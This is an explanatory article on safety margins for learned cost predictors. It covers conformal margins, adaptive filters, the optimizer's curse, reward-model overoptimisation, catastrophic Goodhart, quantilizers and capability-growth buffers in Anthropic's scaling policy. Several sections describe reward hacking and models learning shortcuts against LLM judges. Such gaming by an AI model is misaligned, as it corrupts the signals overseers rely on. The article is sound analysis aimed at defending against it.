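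Planning further ahead requires wider margins, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) explain a standard worst-case bound in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*. If each step multiplies the existing error by at most a and adds at most 1, the total error after j steps is at most 1 + a + a² + … + aʲ⁻¹. After 20 steps, the bound is 8.8 for a = 0.9, 20 for a = 1 and 57 for a = 1.1.

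Xu and colleagues measured the predictor's errors at each step ahead and set a separate conformal margin for each step. In a simulated house, this eliminated temperature violations for two kinds of controller and cut them by 99.4% for a third. They then used separate data to certify how often the controller would meet the limits. The median guarantee for their best method was at least 81.4%, compared with 0% for the conventional version. Longer planning horizons could make the margins so wide that no permitted temperature remained.

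### Small errors that accumulate

A barrier function gives each state of a system a number, which is zero or less if the system can remain safe from that state. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to score each action in each state, so that a controller can check an action without simulating its result. They then calculated how much the controller must tighten the limit on that score if the network's error never exceeds a given bound.

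Their answer depends on a decay parameter, κ, between 0 and 1. In every state, some action reduces a positive B to at most κ times its current value. With κ = 0.9, the system can remove at least a tenth of any excess in one step. The derivation has four steps:

1. Suppose B is at most b. Some action then has a true score of at most b, but the network may score it as high as b + e.
2. The controller must therefore allow scores up to b + e, or it might find no permitted action.
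3. An action that the network scores at b + e may have a true score of b + 2e, which leads to a next state with B up to κ(b + 2e).
4. For the excess not to grow, κ(b + 2e) must be no more than b. The smallest such b is 2κe / (1 − κ).

The engineer tightens the original limit by this amount. The margin is 2e for κ = 0.5, 18e for κ = 0.9 and 198e for κ = 0.99. If the error could reach 0.5, κ = 0.9 would require a margin of 9, which would reduce a limit of 10 to 1.

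He and colleagues derived a slightly larger margin, 2e / (1 − κ), for a network that learns from a safe expert controller. They tested this version on a simulated car with κ = 0.1 and an estimated e of 0.083. The formula gives a margin of 0.18, and they used 0.2. As κ approaches 1, the tightened limit may leave no permitted states. They gave no guarantee for a version trained by reinforcement learning, where κ equals 1 and the learning error may have no bound.

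The required margin depends on both the size of each error and how quickly the system can recover. AI developers have no measured κ for an agent that sends emails or edits files, and some of its actions cannot be undone. If nothing reduces the excess, the same derivation gives a worst-case increase of 2e per step, or 200e over 100 steps. Independent errors that average zero would partly cancel, so their total would grow with the square root of the number of steps. But a cost model that underrates one kind of action will make the same mistake each time the agent repeats that action.

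### Margins that adapt during use

The successive states of a machine are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. Adaptive conformal inference handles this by changing the margin as errors arrive. At step t, it sets the margin from past errors using a working rate εₜ, and then updates that rate:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + λ(ε − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how fast the working rate adjusts. With a target ε of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. The rate is steady when one step in five is a miss.

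*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this to a safety filter, which switches from a controller to a more cautious one when an action looks unsafe. A learned function predicts how safe each action is, and the filter switches when the prediction falls below a threshold that includes the current margin. Recent overestimates of safety increase the margin, so the filter switches earlier. After enough misses, the margin becomes infinite and the cautious controller takes over.

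The guarantee holds without exchangeability. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from ε by at most (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + λ) / (Tλ), where ε₁ is the starting rate. With the values above and a starting rate of 0.2, the difference is at most 17/T, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. For a target of 1 in 1,000 and a matching starting rate, the upper bound on the share of misses falls to 2 in 1,000 after about 21,000 steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, because it limits the long-run average and allows individual failures.

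They tested the filter on a simulated car that steers by camera towards a series of goals. The averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps were:

| Rule | Unsafe steps | Steps under the cautious controller | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, ε = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, ε = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
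| Adaptive, ε = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter led to 61% to 86% fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold because it intervened at better moments. It used the cautious controller about as often. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached. In a simpler simulation with disturbed speed and steering, the adaptive filter's advantage was smaller, with 2.4 unsafe steps per run compared with 3.4 for the fixed threshold.

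In *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjust the margin to minimise total cost instead of aiming for a chosen failure rate. Their example is a drug factory that must reject any product outside a quality limit. A filter with no margin gave an average loss of 1.06. A margin of 0.1 prevented every violation but raised the loss to 1.28, because the factory then ran too far from its best setting. During production, their method searches for the margin that minimises total cost, and it restarts the search if the cost of violations changes.

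Both methods use observed failures to adjust the margin, so they suit harms that are minor, frequent and quickly visible. A chatbot developer could use them to limit rude answers. They would not work for preventing help with a biological weapon, because the first failure may lead to disaster and the developer may never learn which answer contributed to it.

### A high-confidence bound in language-model training

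Chittepu and colleagues' training method adds a statistical margin to the average learned cost. They allowed a 10% chance that their final test would pass a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. Training checks the same data many times, which makes a model look safer than it is, so they enlarged the margin by multiplying one part of it by 4 and the other by 2. They chose these values by experiment.

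In 30 trials with a small model and 1,000 training prompts, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. By the 3/n rule, 30 trials without a failure are just enough to show a failure rate below 10%.

They also trained a larger model once at each of five limits on the average cost: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF, which has no such margin, missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and judged the new method's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. It also preferred the new method for helpfulness, by 55 to 30. In this small sample, the extra margin did not visibly make the model less helpful.

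According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu and others have since replaced the limit on average cost with a limit on the whole distribution of costs. That could stop harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones, but the costs still come from a learned model.

### When the uncertainty estimate is also learned

Chittepu and colleagues' final test uses the same learned cost as their training, so it can miss errors in that cost. Huriot and colleagues' filter measures each error by recalculating the action's safety one step later, largely with the same learned function, so it can miss that function's errors too. The table also relies on this function, since it counts a step as unsafe when the function fell below zero, not when there was a collision.

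The most direct solution is to use held-out human labels. If people judge the calibration cases independently of the cost model, conformal prediction gives a valid margin however poor the model is, since larger errors produce a wider margin. But the guarantee covers only harm as the labellers judge it. If they fail to recognise a dangerous laboratory procedure, the calibration set records its true cost as low and the margin is too small. Low failure rates also require many labels, which are expensive.

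A developer can also train several cost models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists such ensembles among the main responses to errors in reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes combining their scores by taking the average, the worst case, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. For costs, the developer would add that multiple instead. Suppose four models score an output's cost at 7, 7.5, 8 and 9.5. With a limit of 10 and a margin of 1, the output passes on the average of 8 but not on the worst case of 9.5.

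In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) use a filter that permits only plans that stay in regions where an ensemble of models is certain. They explicitly assume that the ensemble's average error is negligible in those regions. They report that exploration was much safer than with earlier ensemble filters, which failed often and did not account for the planner exploiting the model's errors. Their result supports stopping when the models disagree, but agreement is weaker evidence of safety because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

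Developers can combine ensembles with human labels. They divide the error on each labelled calibration case by the ensemble's spread on that case, find the conformal cut-off for these ratios, and multiply it by the spread on each new output to get the margin. The margin is therefore wider where the models disagree more. The average guarantee holds even if the spread predicts the errors poorly, because the labels set the scale. The margin can still be too narrow where the models all make the same error, because it shrinks when they agree.

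In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed reweighting the calibration cases to correct for a change in the inputs, which neither labels nor ensembles do. Types of case that are more common in use than in the calibration set count for more when the developer chooses the cut-off. If biology questions make up 1% of the calibration set but 5% of later traffic, each biology question in the set gets a weight of 5, and the other cases get slightly less than 1.

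Reweighting raises the lowest target for which the data allow a finite margin. With 1,000 cases, that target rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200 for a new biology question in this example. The method also assumes that the relation between an input and its error has not changed, and it cannot give weight to kinds of input missing from the calibration set. Developers usually have to estimate the weights, often with another trained classifier, which brings back some of the circularity.

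*Beyond Aggregate Risk* instead uses a measured shift as a signal to recalibrate. It found that violations under a frozen threshold rise with the size of the shift, so it recommends collecting a new calibration set when the shift nears the point where that threshold would exceed its permitted failure rate.

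## What happens to the margin when a system is optimised against the predictor?

A margin calibrated on ordinary outputs can be too small once a system searches many outputs for the most rewarding one that passes the check, because the search can find outputs whose harm the predictor underestimates.

In the running example, the limit is 10, the margin is 1 and the predictor's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate outputs with true costs spread evenly between 0 and 20. About 450 of them pass the check, and a passing output picked at random has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of exceeding the limit. Now suppose reward rises with true cost, as it might if the fullest answer to a dangerous request also scores as the most helpful. The system then picks the passing output with the highest true cost, which has about a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding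 the limit.

With a million candidates, about 200 outputs above the limit would pass, and the system would almost certainly choose one of them, typically with a true cost of about 10.8. The developer would need a margin of about 2 just to bring the failure rate back to one in five. If reward were unrelated to harm, the rate would stay at one in 2,100 however many candidates the system searched. The right margin therefore depends on the reward and the amount of search as well as the predictor.

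### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When a decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. For equally good options with independent normal errors, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

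*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

In an ordinary decision, the curse may lead only to disappointment, because the choice may still be the best one available. It matters more for a learned constraint, where the estimate decides whether an output is allowed.

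In the worst case, the system chooses the candidate whose cost the predictor underestimates most. With independent normal errors, this largest underestimate averages about 3.2σ among 1,000 candidates and 4.9σ among a million. It grows very slowly, roughly as σ√(2 ln n) for n candidates. With a power-law tail of index 3, in which the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, it grows as the cube root of n. A thousandfold increase in candidates then makes it ten times as large. The table compares the two for σ = 0.5, with the power law scaled to give the same value at 1,000 candidates:

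| Candidates | Normal errors | Power law, index 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 16 |

A developer who trusts the normal column could cover a million candidates by widening the margin from 1.6 to 2.4. But if the tail follows the power law, the margin needed for the same number of candidates is above the limit of 10.

Conformal prediction's guarantee does not hold when a system is optimised against the predictor, because the selected output is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the developer sets the margin at the largest of 1,000 calibration errors, the largest error among 1,000 new candidates has a 50% chance of exceeding it.

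### Why selection is usually milder

An optimiser ranks candidates by their scores and cannot see the errors in them, and real differences between candidates account for much of the selection. Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst possible case, because then only the errors distinguish the options. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for independent, normally distributed true values and errors, in which selecting for higher scores raises each in proportion to its variance.

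Suppose the candidates' true costs have a standard deviation of 2 and the system picks the lowest predicted cost among 1,000. The error variance of 0.25 is then about 6% of the total variance of 4.25. The chosen output's predicted cost is about 6.7 below average, and error accounts for only about 0.4 of that 6.7, compared with 1.6 if all the true costs were equal.

Smith and Winkler propose making this correction in advance by moving each estimate towards a prior expectation, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. Ben-Haim objects that this requires knowing the distributions of true values and errors, and the decision maker may have no source for them.

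Selection also has less effect when candidates share errors, as they often will if they answer the same prompt in similar words. If half the error variance is common to all 1,000 candidates, the largest underestimate averages about 1.1 instead of 1.6. But the shared error can make the predictor wrong about every answer to a prompt.

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) reports a small simulated robotics test in which errors in the constraint signal made the optimiser too cautious but did not cause violations. One version added noise to the robot's distance from obstacles and boundaries, and another used a network that had learned those distances in only half of the workspace. The robot did break both constraints in some runs when the optimiser's model of motion predicted a speed that was wrong by 80%. The evidence is limited, with only five random seeds per version,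 but it shows that a search does not always exploit the constraint's errors.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

The same effect appears when developers train a language model against a learned reward model. It is usually called Goodhart's law, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

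They used two kinds of optimisation: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far each had moved the system, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

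- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly.

Independent normal noise cannot explain the decline, because under the variance formula the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, though by less. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping. This kind of error can grow with optimisation, so a margin based on the original σ would not cover it.

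Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

### Evidence from current models

Developers now often train models using a language model as the judge, which scores each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models this way and graded their answers with both the training judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much per token. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions,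 the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, not make it fall while the other curve rose. Yang and colleagues also found that the late answers had become more uniform and template-like, which suggests the model had learned shortcuts.

The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. This raised the stronger judge's average science score over the last 200 steps to about 57%, compared with 50.4% without the remedy. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.

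*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. If a cost model's average bias grew to 0.5, it would use up half of a margin of 1, even if the random errors did not grow.

The benefit of more preference data grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose from up to 8,192 candidate answers. The best gain in gold score grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range of M, √(ln M) itself grows by only 40%. The data clearly rule out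 growth in proportion to M or √M, though for the smallest proxy they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M.

A more capable system does not necessarily exploit a proxy faster. When Gao and colleagues optimised models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the gap between the two judges was widest for the smallest model. But Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

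### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers commonly penalise KL divergence from a base model, to keep the trained model close to outputs on which the predictor is reasonably accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works depends on the tail of the error, defined as the proxy score minus the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extremes are more common than under any exponential tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. The true value of these policies may be no better than the base model's.

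The proof works by moving a little probability to extremely large errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so the base model produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new policy produces errors that large in 1% of its outputs and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its average error rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of its outputs, the average still rises by at least 10 and the divergence falls to about 0.002. For normal errors with σ = 0.5, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 200.

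A limit on average predicted cost, as in *Safe RLHF*, has the same weakness because a few outputs with enormously underestimated costs could offset many harmful ones. The acceptance rule is less vulnerable because it checks each output separately, so passing by a wide distance has no extra benefit. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. A developer can bound a cost model's scores by capping them.

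If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under the base model that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that those models had light-tailed errors, although the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

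The errors have to be independent of the true value as well as light-tailed. Suppose a predictor is exact for very good and very bad answers and noisy for mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and true value explains why Gao's gold scores fell even though reward models look light-tailed.

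### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the search itself. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The system starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their base probabilities. At q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

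Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets a probability of zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q. This bound holds for any distribution of predictor errors, even if nobody knows what the measure of harm is.

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer makes any output at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model exceeds the true limit once in 100,000 outputs, the quantilizer exceeds it at most once in 1,000. The factor of 100 also holds exactly if a developer samples 1,000 outputs from the base model and picks one at random from the ten with the highest predicted reward. In the heavy-tailed example, the new policy made some outputs about 10 million times as likely, which this quantilizer cannot do. A cap on KL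 divergence allows such increases because the divergence is an average, and large increases for rare outputs add little to it.

The quantilizer gives up some reward for this protection. If predicted rewards follow a normal distribution, sampling from the top 1% of outputs averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 averages 3.24 and the best of a million 4.86, but they can multiply expected harm by up to 1,000 and a million, respectively. Best-of-100 sampling has the same worst-case factor of 100 as the quantilizer but averages 2.51, so the quantilizer gets slightly more reward for the same protection. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that meet such a bound.

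The bound is useful only if the base distribution is safe enough. By the 3/n rule, showing that a base model fails less than once in 100,000 outputs would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. *When to use quantilization* explains that the method assumes people may forget to penalise some failures but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If a base model already gives dangerous answers fairly often, it is not safe enough, because a quantilizer could make those answers 100 times as common.

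Repeated decisions are another difficulty. If an agent quantilizes each of ten actions separately with q = 0.01, a particular sequence can become 100¹⁰ times as likely, so the guarantee is useless for harms that depend on the whole sequence. The factor stays at 100 if the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each action and the agent's situation does not depend on its earlier choices. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it also assumes a kind of independence between harms. An agent that writes a program one line at a time breaks this assumption, because harmless lines can combine into a harmful program.

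### Alternatives to a wider margin

Widening the margin works best when errors are light-tailed and the amount of search is fixed. Otherwise the developer can relabel, use several predictors or restrict the search.

People can label a sample of the optimised system's outputs, and the developer can use those labels to retrain the predictor or reset the margin. This deals with the cause of the problem, because the new calibration cases come from the system in use. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the gold score. By this formula, going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight, which takes four extra rounds of labelling. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began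 to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation always remained.

Collecting labels also takes time, so *CARE* (2026) updates the judge's rubrics during training as new kinds of reward hacking emerge. This is quicker, but a rubric can only cover faults that a person or model has detected.

Averaging four cost models with independent errors halves σ, which reduces the largest underestimate among 1,000 candidates from 1.6 to 0.8. If the models share half of their error variance, it falls only to about 1.3, and adding more models cannot bring it below about 1.1. A pessimistic ensemble, which uses the highest predicted cost, also steers the search away from outputs on which the models disagree, but not from outputs whose cost they all underestimate. Yang and colleagues note that ensembles of reward models require developers to train and run several models, and they see randomly omitting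 criteria as a substitute that needs less compute.

Aouad and colleagues proved that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within a KL divergence of K from the base model can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The same argument applies to predictor errors that are normally distributed under the base model. If their standard deviation is 0.5, a margin of 1 covers the average error of any policy with K up to 2, though individual errors can still exceed it. Choosing the best of about 19 candidates gives a K of 2.

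Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the cap on KL divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of preference data. A lower cap gives up some of the improvement the data could support, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. A cap chosen for one method does not carry over to another, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

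A developer can combine a margin with a safe fallback. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) does this for an optimiser whose safety constraint includes estimated quantities. It sets the margin by conformal prediction and returns to the standard of care when no better option looks safe. Violations stayed below the chosen rate, and a looser tolerance led to better results and fewer fallbacks.

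For common harms that people can recognise, fresh labels are the best of these options because they measure the errors the optimiser has found. For rare and severe harms, a developer cannot collect enough labelled failures to measure those errors, and a cap on how much more likely any output can become than it was under the base model gives stronger protection. A quantilizer sets such a cap, but the developer still needs evidence that the base model is safe.

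## How much margin does capability growth use up between calibrations?

The margin set at one capability test has to cover all the growth before the next, because the developer may train the model further, give it better tools or replace it in between. AI developers therefore can't wait as long to recalibrate as American highway engineers, who went more than twenty years between calibrations of their bridge code.

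### The growth rule

Developers often measure this growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method needs 10²⁵ operations to match what the old method did with 4 × 10²⁵, effective compute has risen fourfold for the same number of operations. The margin, usually called a buffer, is the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous divided by the effective compute at which the test raises the alarm. A ratio makes sense because effective compute, unlike a learned cost score, has a natural zero.

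Let D be the dangerous level and B the buffer, so that the alarm is at D/B. The hardest case is a model that only just avoids the alarm:

1. The test places the model just below D/B.
2. The test may draw out less than the model can do. If this elicitation gap is worth a factor E in effective compute, the model's true level is up to E × D/B.
3. Effective compute grows by a factor G a year. When the next test comes, T years later, the level has reached E × Gᵀ × D/B.
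4. That level must not exceed D, so B must be at least E × Gᵀ.

Taking logarithms gives ln B ≥ ln E + T ln G, which has the same form as the margin m in the acceptance rule. The elicitation gap uses up a fixed amount of the margin, and growth uses up more each month.

We can base G on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which estimates that better algorithms alone raise efficiency about sixfold a year. With no growth in computation and no elicitation gap (E = 1), the buffer would have to be about 1.6 (6^0.25) for tests three months apart and about 2.4 (6^0.5) for tests six months apart.

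Developers have also been using more computation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) uses an estimate that the computation used for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024. It also includes gains of 2.8-fold a year from better algorithms and, as an informal estimate, threefold a year from post-training enhancements such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year.

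| Assumed growth | G | Buffer for tests every 3 months | Buffer for tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms alone (Ho and colleagues) | 6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| The same, with 4.2-fold growth in computation | 25 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic's 2024 estimate | 35 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Twice the rate of progress in Anthropic's estimate | 1,225 | 5.9 | 35 |

The second row leaves out the threefold gain from post-training. Ho and colleagues worked from benchmark scores, which probably include some of that gain already.

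The rule also assumes smooth growth, but effective compute grows much faster during a single training run than the yearly average. Suppose a run lasts 120 days at a steady pace and ends with 24 times the effective compute of the last model the developer tested. It reaches four times that model's effective compute on day 20 and six times on day 30. A developer who tests only on calendar dates could go the whole run without testing.

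### How large is the elicitation gap?

E covers only methods that existed at the time of the test and that the testers failed to use. Methods invented later belong in G, and counting them in both would make the buffer too large.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured the benefit of such methods by the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Most of the enhancements they surveyed matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. At G = 35, overlooking one method equivalent to a fivefold increase uses up more of the buffer than three months of growth. The buffer needed rises from 2.4 to about 12 for quarterly tests, and from 5.9 to about 30 for half-yearly ones.

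Other evidence is harder to convert into a value for E. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited far more software vulnerabilities with better tools and prompts, but calculating E from that result requires knowing how much extra training would have produced the same improvement.

Gaps also arise in developers' own tests. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason in writing before it answers. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Safety training can widen the gap too, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may appear unable to do it. The 2024 policy therefore requires testers to use versions of the model without such training.

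### If growth speeds up after the buffer is set

When the rate of progress doubles, a developer makes two years' progress in one, so G becomes G². Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of ninefold yearly growth becoming 81-fold. Doubling the time between tests would have the same effect on the buffer.

The rule can be rearranged to give the longest safe interval:

T ≤ ln(B/E) / ln G

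With a buffer of 6, an elicitation gap of 2 and G = 35, tests can be up to 113 days apart. If the rate of progress doubles, the limit falls to 56 days. A developer who still tested every three months would then need a buffer of about 12. If it kept the buffer at 6, a model that just avoided the alarm could be at almost twice the dangerous level by the next test.

There is evidence that such a change has already happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research there. If the earlier rate was 35-fold a year, the growth a quarterly test must cover has risen from a factor of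 2.4 to between 3.2 and 14. The upper end is more than double the largest buffer Anthropic has specified.

Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist points out (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. Both doublings could be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, G has risen once and may now stay at its new level. If AI research assistants are the cause, G could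 rise again before the next calibration. In either case, a buffer based on growth before late 2025 is too small.

Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI's contribution to research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

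### Anthropic's buffers from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger the alarm and the dangerous level. The buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could safely continue during the tests.

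A fourfold increase leaves a factor of 1.5 of the sixfold buffer for everything else. By the company's later estimate, three months of post-training enhancements take up a factor of 3^0.25, or about 1.3, which leaves about 1.1 for the elicitation gap and for growth during the tests. In the 120-day run described earlier, testers would have ten days before the increase went from fourfold to sixfold. The buffer was therefore large enough only if the tests drew out nearly everything the model could do and staff finished them quickly.

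In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the other interval from three months to six. It said the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Its latest round had finished three days late, and the company said the delay had improved the quality of the results.

This change accepts a larger T in return for a smaller E. Six months of post-training enhancements contribute a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the shorter interval, so the longer interval reduces the required buffer only if the extra time shrinks the elicitation gap by more than a factor of about 1.3. That is plausible, because a single overlooked technique can make a large difference. But even with perfect elicitation, a fourfold increase and six months of enhancements multiply to 6.9, which is more than the old buffer.

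Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same revision. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently. It also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer, and had relied there on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

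Several looser requirements replaced the buffer. Staff had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold and informally forecast how much its results would improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. For automated AI research, the company first tested for an easier ability, doing software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This test is also a buffer, but it is defined by task difficulty, so it needs no conversion into compute.

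Version 3, from February 2026, has neither a numerical buffer nor a compute trigger. Its fourth revision, version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It does the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

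In 30 days, growth could reach a factor of 1.3 at G = 35, or 1.8 if the pace of progress has doubled. For an internal model, the 30 days start when the company makes its determination, which may be some time after training ends. Under the 2023 policy, an alarm would have automatically stopped training if the stronger safeguards were not ready, but a risk report does not.

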